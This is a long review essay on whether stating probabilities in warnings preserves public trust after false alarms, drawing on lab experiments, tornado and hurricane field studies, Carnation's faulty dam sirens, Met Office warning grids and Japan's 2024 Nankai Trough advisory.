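The explanation that best fits this pattern is directionality, meaning whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening. "A small chance of flooding" makes people think about a flood, while "flooding is doubtful" makes them think about staying dry, even if both speakers have about the same probability in mind. Percentages mostly draw attention to the event happening, although low ones are ambiguous. People seem to judge the forecaster by whether the outcome matches the direction of the phrase.

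This would explain all the results in the table. "Unlikely" points away from the event, so it looks wrong when the event occurs and right when it doesn't. "20%" points weakly towards the event, so a forecaster who uses it loses less credibility when the event occurs and gains less when it doesn't. "Likely" and "70%" both point towards the event, so people treat them alike.

Collins and Mandel tested the explanation further by asking participants, before they learned the outcome, how clearly the adviser had communicated a probability and how clearly the adviser had recommended buying or not buying. The adviser had made no recommendation at all. Participants who read "unlikely" nevertheless thought the recommendation clearer than the probability, and those who read "25%" thought the probability clearer. (One sentence in the results says that low numbers conveyed a clearer recommendation than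 low-probability words did. This seems to be a slip, since the rest of the paper argues the opposite.)

The adviser's credibility depended mostly on whether this inferred advice had worked out. The researchers also scored each forecast by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, but this score had almost no relation to credibility once they controlled for the inferred advice. Credibility correlated much less with the success of the inferred advice among people who saw numbers (0.25) than among those who saw words (0.70), so numbers did make people somewhat less inclined to treat a forecast as advice that had succeeded or failed. In the first experiment, the group that read "20%" was the only one whose judgement of the adviser did not depend much on the outcome.

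A simpler possible explanation is that people take "unlikely" to mean something close to zero, which would give them good reason to be harsh when the event occurs. Jenkins and colleagues describe studies in which people saw a chart of past outcomes, such as how far floods had travelled, and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart, which made the event's chance 0%. They did not do this with numerical probabilities. But when Collins and Mandel asked people to translate the adviser's "unlikely" into a percentage, the average answer was 48%, which is much too high to fit this explanation. It is also suspiciously high for any reading of the word, and some participants may have given the chance that the stock would not rise. The answers varied so widely that they are weak evidence either way.

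A better test keeps the probability about the same and changes only the direction of the phrase. Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, did this for both surprising and expected outcomes, and in both cases forecasters lost credibility when the direction of the phrase didn't match the outcome. A poster by Jenkins and Harris describes the experiment with surprising outcomes, in which 436 people read about a flooding river. In the high-probability condition, some read that there was a "good chance" of the water reaching 7 km and others that this was "not entirely definite". People in pilot studies had translated these phrases as about 80% and 70%. When the water did not come that far, the forecaster who had said "good chance" lost significantly more credibility.

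For low probabilities, the phrases were "small chance" and "doubtful", and the event occurred. The choice of phrase affected how correct the forecast seemed but had no significant effect on credibility, possibly because "small chance" is ambiguous in direction.

The result for "good chance" raises a problem for probabilistic warnings. A warning is meant to make people think about the event, so its wording nearly always points towards it, and a non-event then looks like an error. "A 70% chance of flooding" points the same way as "flood warning", so if only direction mattered, the number would offer little protection. The forecaster could limit the damage by saying a flood is "not entirely definite", but that phrase would probably also discourage people from preparing. Prike et al., in *How Safe is this Trip*, found that people judging travel risks did not distinguish "likely" from "very likely",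 or "unlikely" from "very unlikely", so a forecaster who relies on words may convey the direction and little else.

None of these experiments included a binary alert, so they do not show how one compares with a stated probability. "Likely" already expresses doubt, whereas most official alerts give no sign of how likely the event is. The lack of a difference between "likely" and "70%" may only mean that expressing doubt protects a forecaster's credibility equally well in words or numbers.

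### Readers who already doubt the evidence

How people react when a source admits uncertainty also depends on what they already believed. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, asked about 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. The participants then read either that mRNA vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that they were not. Half of them also read that this evidence was uncertain, and why. All participants then rated their trust in the information and its source.

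Admitting uncertainty lowered trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and raised it among people who didn't. When a report admitted uncertainty, people who thought vaccines were safe trusted it less if it found no link and more if it found one. People who thought vaccines were unsafe did the reverse. A second experiment, with 1,001 people and evidence about changes in extreme weather, produced the same overall pattern. The researchers suggest that doubt makes an unwelcome finding seem less at odds with a reader's beliefs and a welcome finding seem more at odds with them.

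This may help to explain why studies often disagree about how admitting uncertainty affects trust. Some find that it raises trust, and others that it lowers trust or has no effect. The average effect in a study may depend on how many participants were sceptical at the start. This does not explain all of the disagreement, because an earlier series of experiments on immigration, unemployment and climate figures found no dependence on prior beliefs. Dries and colleagues think the messages in those experiments may not have been controversial enough for prior beliefs to matter.

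The finding suggests one way that admitting uncertainty could protect against the cry-wolf effect. People who have heard several false alarms expect the next warning to be false too, so it contradicts what they believe. If they react like the vaccine sceptics, an admission of doubt should raise their trust, while it might slightly lower the trust of people who have not yet been disappointed. The advantage of admitting uncertainty would then grow with the number of false alarms. But this is an extrapolation from experiments in which the uncertainty concerned existing evidence, the text expressed it in words without a probability, and participants never learned who was right.

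### Fear of blame for an unlikely risk

The wording of a warning can also affect whether anybody issues it. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources if nothing happens. People hesitated more when they would be the only one warning, or when the risk was speculative and lacked objective evidence.

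In one study, 397 Americans imagined they were biologists who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. A $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent all the harm but would be wasted if the virus never emerged. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. Their worry about blame averaged 4.12 if named and 2.90 if anonymous.

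Another study varied the probability by asking 539 participants to imagine warning of a storm. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for the others it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were about equal. Those warning of the 1% risk were more worried about blame (4.39 against 3.65) and more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. The number of possible deaths changed along with the probability, so the study can't show that the low probability alone caused the greater worry. In a similar comparison, 500 AI researchers were more worried about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than of a likely but moderate one (3.56 against 2.96).

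These figures measure the blame that people expect. There is less evidence about the blame they actually receive, but it suggests that their worry is partly justified. Caviola and colleagues asked people to judge somebody else's decision to warn. Participants found the decision less justifiable if the risk had not occurred, even though the evidence at the time of the warning was the same. Judges and lawyers made the same error, which psychologists call outcome bias.

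Stating the probability seems to reduce the blame. In another of the ten studies, the risk did not occur, and people found a warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warner had called the risk unlikely but still worth addressing. Of the experiments on single outcomes, this is the closest to a direct test of probabilistic warnings, because it compared warnings with and without a stated likelihood.

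The comparison still leaves two things unresolved. Participants may have reacted to the argument that the risk was worth addressing as much as to the likelihood, and LeClerc's failed attempts to explain his salting program suggest that such arguments are not always persuasive. It also covers only the case in which nothing happened, so it can't separate a protective effect from higher trust overall. Collins and Mandel deliberately accepted a similar limit by asking for ratings only after the outcome, because they thought it unnatural to ask people to judge an adviser they knew almost nothing about. They varied the probability and asked about blame, but they combined the blame ratings with those for accuracy and trust, so their experiments can't show how blame alone depends on the stated probability.

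### What a single rating leaves out

A cry-wolf effect is a loss of credibility that builds up over repeated failures, and ratings after one outcome can't show how it builds. Suppose an experiment finds that one failed "70%" lowers a forecaster's credibility by 0.5 points and one failed alert lowers it by 1. After four failures, the gap would be 2 points if every failure had the same effect, but it would still be half a point if people formed their opinion mostly from the first. The gap might also close, as people who heard only the alert learn how often alerts fail and stop being disappointed.

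Listeners also need more than one outcome to check a stated probability. If the event followed only four of ten independent 70% forecasts, they would have reason to suspect the forecaster, since a calibrated one would do that badly only about 5% of the time. A forecaster who had said "likely" each time could defend the same record because the word is vague. Numbers may therefore protect an honest forecaster for longer than words do and expose an exaggerating one sooner, but a study would need many rounds to detect either effect.

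The stories also leave out the burden that false alarms place on people who respond to them. Participants who read the volcano story didn't have to pack a car or miss work, and the investors lost only imaginary money. Bolton and Katok's repeated game used real money but had no plain alerts. Collins and Mandel propose letting people choose repeatedly between two advisers with the same error rate, one using words and the other numbers. To test the cry-wolf effect, such an experiment would also need an adviser who issues plain alerts, and enough false alarms to give people a reason to switch advisers.

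## Field studies of whether false alarms reduce response

Stating a probability can protect people's response to warnings only if false alarms weaken that response. Students in the road-salting experiment trusted their source a little less when it gave more unnecessary advice, but they were risking virtual money. Researchers who study real disasters have often doubted that the effect matters. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no cry-wolf effect, and several newer analyses of tornado warnings that found one.

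American tornado warnings are useful for studying whether false alarms reduce response, because forecasters issue many of them and most are false. Between 2009 and early 2014, 74% were not followed by a tornado. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

### Deaths where false alarms are common

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's intensity and the length of advance warning. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They also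 estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

These are large effects on the outcome that matters most, and they don't depend on anyone's memory. But the study has no data on what people did when warned, so it is an inference that false alarms led them to ignore warnings. Other differences between places could produce the same pattern. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, note that the southeastern United States has frequent, weak, short-lived tornadoes, which raise concern about false alarms. It also has many mobile homes, which offer little protection and contribute to its high death toll. A regression can control for such differences only to the extent that its variables measure them.

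Simmons and Sutter also estimated that false alarms and lead time, the interval between a warning and the tornado, had similar-sized effects on casualties. They concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by trading more misses for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Roulston and Smith had recommended, on theoretical grounds, a higher warning threshold when the public is intolerant of false alarms, and the Weather Service later moved in that direction. According to Lim and colleagues, false alarms, detection rates and lead times have all fallen since 2012. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning". Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but by his earlier estimate the shorter notice would cancel much of the gain.

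### What people did after a warning

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within a month of 17 events, most of them real tornadoes, and completed 804 interviews. They asked whether people had done anything to protect themselves and, if so, what. They matched the answers to each county's actual false alarm ratio over the three years up to the event.

Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any action by about 18%. If half of the people in one county would act, about 45% would act in a county where the ratio was that much higher. The same difference reduced the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%. They believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking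 false alarm ratios to protective behaviour, and they urged readers to interpret it with significant caution.

There are good reasons for that caution. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to interview took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, about twice the share in the counties studied. The published fit statistics imply that the main regression used only about 370 of the 804 interviews, presumably because the others lacked an answer to some question. The false alarm ratio also had only one value per county, so the researchers were comparing just 17 places. They report no adjustment for this, so their margins of error are probably too narrow.

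Another problem is that the three years used to calculate the false alarm ratio included the year of the event itself. A violent tornado lowered its county's ratio because its warning counted as a hit, and it also gave residents a strong reason to shelter. In Tulsa and Denver, the event was a false alarm, which raised the ratio and gave residents less reason to shelter. The regression had no measure of tornado strength, so some of the apparent effect could come from the event itself rather than from what people had learned earlier.

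### How often people think the warnings are wrong

Most of the people whom Trainor and colleagues interviewed had not noticed many false alarms, whereas the usual account of the cry-wolf effect assumes that people notice them and lose faith as a result. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. In the main analysis, the county's actual ratio did not predict residents' ratings, and those ratings did not predict whether people took action.

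Lim and colleagues found an even wider gap between perceived and actual false alarm rates in four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. Participants put the frequency of false tornado alarms at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100. The actual ratio in their counties over the previous five years averaged 87% to 88%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning had been false. The correlation between the perceived and actual figures was about 0.01.

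People have few ways of learning the actual false alarm rate. The Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false, or why. Someone who comes up from the basement may see broken branches, hear that a tornado hit the next town, and conclude that the warning was right, even though the official record may count it as a false alarm.

When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and some of them said they had been lied to. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said that false alarms did not exist. People who thought of false alarms as unjustified tended to consider them more common, though the correlation was weak. (The regression table gives this relationship the opposite sign, probably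 because the software reported the figure for people who did not use that definition.) A forecaster estimating how much trust people lose with each false alarm therefore has to consider whether they blame anyone for it.

The survey questions may also make the public seem less informed than it is. Both research teams asked how frequent false alarms were, which a person can answer without estimating the share of warnings that are false. The southeastern counties averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years. Someone who hears two or three warnings a year, all false, might reasonably say that false alarms are infrequent. Lim and colleagues also asked how accurate tornado alerts were, and the average answer was about 64%. If people had been thinking of the share of warnings that are false, those who reported more false alarms should have reported lower accuracy. The two answers were almost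 unrelated, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.03.

### No loss of response in the Southeast

Lim and colleagues also asked whether people had taken physical action, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies, after an alert about a past tornado. The county's actual false alarm ratio made no detectable difference. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 3% to 6% higher odds of acting, well within the range of chance. The number of warnings issued in the county also made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against both warning fatigue and a cry-wolf effect.

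People who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to act, with about 8% higher odds for every ten points of perceived frequency. The researchers call this counterintuitive and ask for further study. People who follow the weather closely are likely to notice more false alarms and also to act on warnings more often. A survey taken at one time can't separate this from an effect of the false alarms themselves, so the result probably doesn't mean that false alarms make people safer. People who thought the alerts were more accurate were also more likely to act, with about 17% higher odds for every ten points of perceived accuracy.

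Participants gave mixed accounts of how they respond after false alarms. While 58% agreed that they were more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, 44% said they were more critical of it and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding, a delay that may matter in a tornado. When explaining why they had not acted, 1,341 people said they had not believed the storm was a threat, 868 pointed to an earlier experience that suggested they were safe, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. Some of the 868 may have been describing a cry-wolf effect, but disbelief in the alert was a less common reason than the judgement that the storm was not dangerous.

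People's emotions after false tornado warnings suggest one reason why the cry-wolf effect may be weaker in the field than in the laboratory. When a warning turned out to be false, relief was 1.6 points higher on a five-point scale than during the warning, and anger did not change. A family that sheltered unnecessarily can be relieved that its house is still standing, whereas a road manager who salted unnecessarily has only lost money.

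### Why the tornado studies disagree

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked false alarms and misses to people's trust in the Weather Service, and that trust to what people said they would do in a future tornado. Both kinds of error lowered trust, and people with less trust had weaker intentions to respond. This fits the usual account of the cry-wolf effect, but people may not act as they say they will. In the data of Trainor and colleagues, trust in local weather providers was slightly lower where the actual false alarm ratio was higher (a correlation of −0.12), but it had almost no correlation with whether people sheltered (0.02).

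The table compares the main results.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths, 1986–2004 | 12–29% more deaths per standard deviation |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio, three years | Action in the past month | Odds about 18% lower per ten points |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Action in the past month | No detectable effect |
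| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio, five years | Recalled action in a past tornado | No detectable effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Recalled action in a past tornado | Odds about 8% higher per ten points |
| Ripberger and colleagues | False alarms and misses | Trust and intended action | Both lower |

Chance doesn't easily explain the conflicting findings on actual false alarm ratios. For each ten-point increase in the ratio, the pooled southeastern surveys give a range of plausible effects from a 2% fall in the odds of acting to an 11% rise. The range for Trainor and colleagues is a fall of 6% to 29%. The two ranges don't overlap, but they would if the second were wide enough to reflect a comparison of only 17 counties.

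Part of the difference may come from the places studied. Lim and colleagues compared people within one region and controlled for their state and type of housing. Trainor and colleagues compared places as different as Denver, the Bronx and rural Oklahoma without controlling for region. The effect of false alarms was smaller in Lim and colleagues' study, as it should be if regional habits were behind it.

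The southeastern surveys were also poorly suited to detecting a real effect. Nearly all the warnings there were false, so the surveys mostly compared counties where the great majority of warnings were false with counties where all of them were, and people may not react to that difference. With about 13 warnings per county, a single tornado changes the false-alarm ratio by about eight percentage points, so the official ratio only roughly reflects what residents experienced. This imprecision pushes the estimated effect towards zero. The southeastern participants were also recalling events that could be years old, whereas Trainor and colleagues called people within a month.

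Smaller studies also disagree. Lim and colleagues cite a survey of Nebraska undergraduates in which students who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues found. They also cite research on the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, where residents accustomed to frequent false alarms did not respond promptly. Another team found only a weak, non-significant relationship between earlier false alarms and plans to shelter.

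The casualty study covers the most tornadoes over the longest period, and it is the main reason to think that false alarms lead to more deaths. The survey evidence that they do so by reducing response is much weaker. A modest loss of response seems more likely than none, though some data support no loss in the Southeast.

### Evacuating again after a hurricane missed

An unnecessary hurricane evacuation is a far greater burden than spending half an hour in a basement during a tornado warning. A family may lose several days' work and pay for fuel and a motel. If the burden of a false alarm causes the cry-wolf effect, the effect should be clearer for hurricanes than for tornadoes.

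Trainor and colleagues cite several researchers who found that false alarms do not significantly affect people's later decisions to take protective action. They include the geographers Dow and Cutter (1998), whose paper *Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Orders* examines how coastal residents respond when they are told to evacuate more than once.

One possible explanation is that residents may see the evacuation as a narrow escape instead of a mistake, because they can watch on television as the hurricane that turned away hits another stretch of coast. Another is that people who left last time tend to be quicker to leave in general. A researcher who compares them with people who stayed has to separate that tendency from any effect of the false alarm.

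WKMG's *Hurricane fatigue* (June 2026) reported that mental health specialists in Florida see a cycle of stress and exhaustion that leads some residents to ignore evacuation orders. This is closer to warning fatigue than to the cry-wolf effect, because the specialists blame repeated threats and not only mistaken ones. The report gives their professional opinion but does not measure how many people stay behind for this reason.

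### The dam sirens of Carnation

Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies downstream of an earthen dam that Seattle's water utility owns. The utility tested the warning sirens every Wednesday at noon. On a dry July morning in 2020, a malfunctioning control panel set off the sirens for 38 minutes, although the dam was intact. The city manager said afterwards that most people in town had taken the alarm seriously (Fox News, 2020).

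The sirens kept giving false alarms, eight in four years according to KUOW's *Multiple false alarms warning of a dam failure*. The town's mayor, Jim Ribail, told the Snoqualmie Valley Record that he went to Evacuation Hill, where residents are meant to gather, during three of them and "no one showed up" (*A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible*, 2025). The town and the utility switched the sirens off in the spring of 2024. When High Country News asked Ribail about relying on text alerts and other systems instead, he said that "risking false alarms again is just as bad" (*Tolt River Dam false alarms prompt worry and distrust*).

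The City of Seattle's *Tolt Early Warning System Independent Review* (2025) reported that some residents, public officials and city staff had lost confidence in the sirens. It attributed this to frequent tests and unplanned soundings as well as false alarms. The weekly test sounded about 26 times as often as the false alarms, so warning fatigue and the cry-wolf effect are hard to separate here.

This decline is much clearer than any recorded in the tornado surveys, but the evidence for it is mainly one man's account. Nobody counted how many people left town by another road, and by the later alarms many residents may have learned from their phones within minutes that the sirens were false alarms. The conditions also favoured a strong effect, because every alarm was false and nothing in the sky suggested that one might be true. Jeannette Sutton, who researches emergency communication, told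 High Country News that people downstream of a failing dam see no sign of danger until it is too late.

Ignoring the sirens may even have been a reasonable response to the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the dam had a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any year. If the sirens sounded falsely twice a year, the chance that any one sounding was genuine would be about one in 20,000. If they sounded falsely only once in twenty years, it would be about one in 500.

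Announcing a probability would not have helped Carnation, because the false alarms came from faulty equipment and not from a forecaster's uncertain judgement. The sirens needed fixing, but city officials complained in their reply to the reviewers that they still had no clear timetable for the repairs.

### Warnings without a number

None of these warnings stated a probability. Trainor and colleagues describe the Weather Service's tornado warnings as deterministic, and the Carnation sirens and hurricane evacuation orders were also either on or off. Hurricane forecasters were publishing probabilities by 1984, when the Weather Service issued E. J. Baker's report on the public's response to them, so some coastal residents may have heard a probability as well. But the evacuation studies don't compare residents who heard one with residents who didn't.

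The field studies therefore can't show whether including a probability in warnings preserves response, but they do limit how much it could help. If false alarms don't reduce response in the Southeast, a probability can't prevent a reduction there. If the estimate of Trainor and colleagues is right, each ten-point increase in false alarms lowers the odds of acting by 18%, and a probability could at most prevent that drop.

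The field studies also reveal a danger that the laboratory games could not, which is that accurate probabilities might weaken the response to tornado warnings. In theory, stated probabilities protect trust in a source most when people overestimate how reliable its alerts are, as people who hear tornado warnings seem to do. But they overestimate partly because they don't notice the false alarms, so they have lost less trust than the record would justify. An accurate probability would correct them. It would average about one in four nationally and about one in eight in the counties that Lim and colleagues surveyed. Stated probabilities made students in the road-salting experiment under-react to extreme cold, and people who heard "25%" instead of "tornado warning" might lose less trust after the next false alarm but still be less likely to take shelter.

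## Warning services that publish probabilities

Several official services publish probabilities, so their record could show whether people stop acting when they hear a low number and whether they keep listening when nothing happens. Most research on these services has examined only whether people understand the numbers and like having them. The closest to a real test comes from Japan, where officials announced in 2024 that the chance of a great earthquake had risen, and none came.

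### What 327 studies can support

*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), funded by the US National Weather Service, gathered 327 studies of how probability information affects decisions about protection. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), reaches two main conclusions, neither of them about trust. Average people can make sense of probabilities if forecasters present them well, and probabilities generally improve decision quality.

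In their detailed findings, the reviewers write that nearly all the studies comparing probabilities with plain forecasts found better decisions, higher trust or better understanding, and they cite 15 studies for this. A study needed only one of these benefits to count, so an experiment that improved decisions but left trust unchanged supports the statement as well as one that raised trust. The 15 studies are also not fully independent, because Susan Joslyn, who ran the road-salting experiments with LeClerc, is an author of at least eight of them. At least five of the 15 are laboratory experiments, including Bolton and Katok's game.

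Two researchers scored each of the 327 studies from 1 to 3 on whether its results would apply to the public, whether it had established cause and effect, and how relevant it was to weather. Studies of how people understand and use probabilities scored highest. Those that compared ways of writing the numbers tended to establish cause and effect well, but their participants were rarely representative of the American population. The scores do not measure whether participants faced real danger, and Ripberger and colleagues do not report how many studies observed real behaviour. They also left out most qualitative research, which would include many interviews with people who had lived through a warning.

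The reviewers call for more research on how people combine probability and severity when they judge unlikely disasters, and they note that people are especially prone to misread percentages for rare events. In LeClerc's experiment on extreme cold, adding a probability did the most harm for such events. The review is therefore good evidence that probabilities help with ordinary decisions and fair evidence that they raise trust overall, but it does not address whether trust then falls more slowly with each false alarm.

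### Rain chances and coloured warnings

American forecasts have included the chance of rain for decades. Most days with a 30% forecast stay dry, so people have seen thousands of forecasts that would count as false alarms if read as yes-or-no predictions. This doesn't seem to have turned them against the probabilities. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the UK Met Office, cites surveys in which most Americans considered rain probabilities important. About 70% preferred a forecast with uncertainty information or were willing to receive one, and 7% wanted only a single prediction.

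This is mildly encouraging, but carrying an umbrella unnecessarily is little trouble, and there is no similar public that received rain forecasts without probabilities over the same decades. Researchers have mostly studied what people think the number means. In several surveys, many people could not explain that a 30% chance means rain on about three in ten days with that forecast, and some thought it meant rain over 30% of the area. Ripberger and colleagues recommend spelling this out. Their sample tornado forecast gives a 2% chance and adds that a tornado will occur within 25 miles on 1 in 50 days like today.

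Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues report in *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support* that the Weather Service is calling on its regional offices to use more probabilities. A guide for its forecasters, *Tailoring Probabilistic Information to Community Needs*, cites the 2022 review as evidence that using probabilities can increase trust. Forecasters who read the guide may expect more protection after a failed forecast than the review supports.

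The UK Met Office's severe weather warnings give the likelihood of the weather's impacts as a category such as "low" or "medium", without a percentage. Forecasters tick one box in a grid that plots this likelihood against the severity of the impacts, and the box determines the colour of the warning.

Mylne describes a 2018 experiment by Mu and colleagues that compared the full grid with the colour alone. Participants who saw both the likelihood and the impact made decisions with higher expected payoffs, although they still paid more attention to the colour than to the details behind it. A third group saw the grid without the tick, so they could learn that the colour had a complicated origin but nothing more about this particular warning.

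In another Met Office project, more than 8,000 people played an online game as an ice-cream seller deciding where and when to sell. Players who saw a rain symbol with no number overestimated the chance of rain, on average, while those who saw the probability made better choices. In theory, people who overestimate the chance of rain from a plain forecast stand to lose the most trust when it fails, but the players were not reacting to repeated failed forecasts.

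Overall, Mylne judges probabilities very favourably, but he relies heavily on the 2022 review, so his conclusion adds little independent support. None of the Met Office research he describes followed people who received a real severe weather warning and then saw calm weather.

### Severity and the choice of likelihood

A grid with separate scales for likelihood and severity works only if forecasters judge the two separately. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, with 363 participants, mainly from the weather services of Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia and Vietnam. Each participant read scenarios that gave the numerical chance of a particular impact, such as flood damage, and clicked a box on the grid that the World Meteorological Organization recommends. The grid has four levels of likelihood,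 from "very low" to "high", and four levels of severity.

When the stated chance was the same, forecasters chose higher likelihood categories for severe impacts than for minor ones, even though they also used the severity scale to show how serious the event was.

The effect varied between countries. In the larger study, with 213 people, it was significant in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. The 150-person pilot had found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. Over the whole task, 79% of participants in Vietnam gave severe impacts higher likelihoods, compared with 47% in the Philippines. In every country, though, participants who judged an impact more severe also tended to give it a higher likelihood.

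Most forecasters did not think they were raising the likelihood because the impact was severe. When the researchers showed them two filled-in grids and asked which they would issue, only 17% to 32% in each country picked the one with the raised likelihood.

Forecasters can damage calibration by raising a storm's probability label because its consequences worry them. Suppose a service uses "medium" for a 50% chance and "low" for a 20% chance. A forecaster has 40 possible severe storms to classify, 20 with a 50% chance and 20 with a 20% chance, and she labels them all "medium" because she is worried about the consequences. About 14 of the 40 will occur, so her "medium" warnings for severe storms come true 35% of the time instead of 50%. Her false alarm ratio for these warnings rises from 50% to 65%, while the ratio for minor storms stays at 50% if she labels those correctly.

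People who receive the warning may then inflate the likelihood again. When the same participants translated boxes on the grid back into percentages, they gave higher numbers for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same likelihood category. A storm with a 20% chance could therefore become "medium" on the grid, which a listener could take to mean more than 50%. If ten such storms in a row failed to arrive, this would count against the source more than a hundred times as heavily as if the listener had heard 20%.

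Liefgreen and colleagues argue that leaning towards a higher probability can be rational when a forecaster is unsure of the probability and understating a deadly flood would be far worse than overstating it. They add that a red warning is so disruptive that forecasters might lean the other way. But a forecaster who leans upwards is also making a decision that belongs to the user.

Publishing the original percentage would remove the step where these forecasters distorted it. This would not help much if severity had already influenced the percentage. The researchers supplied the percentages in the study, but in practice forecasters often have to estimate them, and Liefgreen and colleagues expect severity to have more influence when the probabilities are uncertain. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so the size of the effect in real warnings is unknown.

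### Japan's advisory of August 2024

On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki in south-western Japan. It was at one end of the zone where the government expects the next great Nankai Trough earthquake, which could cause enormous damage along the Pacific coast. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory under a system that dates from 2017, saying that the chance of a great earthquake was higher than normal. The advisory covered 707 municipalities, and the government asked people to carry on with daily life for the next week while checking their preparations.

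The official guidelines put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within a week of such a shock at about 0.4%, and the agency and the newspapers repeatedly described it as one in several hundred. The Japan Times (2024) gave 0.5% to 0.6%. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024), in *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning*, write that the great earthquakes come every 100 to 200 years. That makes the chance in an ordinary week 0.01% to 0.02%, so the advisory meant that a great earthquake was some 20 to 40 times more likely than usual but still very unlikely. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen doubt that this earthquake raised the chance much, because it was probably too far from the part of the fault that breaks in a great one.

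The agency lifted the advisory on 15 August. One uneventful week is almost no evidence against a 0.4% forecast, so anyone who had understood the official number had no reason to lose trust. Such a week shifts the odds against the forecast by a factor of 1.004, and it would take 748 of them to shift the odds by a factor of 20.

Most people did not absorb the message of the 2024 Nankai Trough earthquake advisory. The University of Tokyo surveyed people in the affected region while the advisory was in effect. Ohtani and Hayashi's *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* reports that 30% thought a large earthquake would happen and another 45% expected a smaller one. Jiji Press' *20 Pct Take No Action over Nankai Trough Quake Warning* (2024) reports that about a fifth of those who knew of the advisory did nothing in particular, and only 2.1% changed travel plans.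 The survey's director, Naoya Sekiya, thought that "you may carry on as usual" had made a stronger impression on people than the call for caution.

Ohtani and Hayashi ran their own online survey on 20–22 August, once it was clear that nothing had happened. They had asked many of the same questions in July 2023, before any advisory, and compared the answers of 2,800 people from each year across seven prefectures. In one question, they asked people to estimate the chance of a great earthquake within a week of an advisory. The percentages in the table come from the counts in their chart.

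| Chance of a great earthquake within a week | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 62% | 30% |
| 10% or 25% | 27% | 33% |
| 1% or less | 11% | 37% |

People's beliefs had moved much closer to the official figure, but 63% still gave an answer of at least 10%, which is 25 times that figure. The true shift may also be smaller than it looks. The 2024 survey offered an extra choice of 0.1%, which may have lowered some answers, and it excluded anyone who hadn't heard of the advisory. It also asked people to recall what they thought when they first heard the news, and Ohtani and Hayashi suspect that many instead gave the view they held after a quiet week.

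They raise the possibility that a week of official statements about "one in several hundred" did little to correct people's overestimates, and that people revised them because no megaquake came. This is plausible, and it matters for probabilistic warnings because a published number can protect a source's credibility only among people who take it in. A person who believed the chance was 80% had good reason, after the quiet week, to think the advisory was wrong. The advisory's official name includes the words for "megaquake caution", which Ohtani and Hayashi argue sounds like a prediction. They suggest a name that refers to strengthening preparations.

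Most people surveyed wanted the advisories to continue: 32% wanted them issued in the same way and 42% wanted better explanations. Another 20% wanted them only when the chance was higher, and 5% wanted them stopped. Ohtani and Hayashi point out that most of these people probably lost nothing. Some towns had closed beaches, railways had cancelled or slowed express trains, and tourists had cancelled bookings, so a survey of hotel owners might have produced different results.

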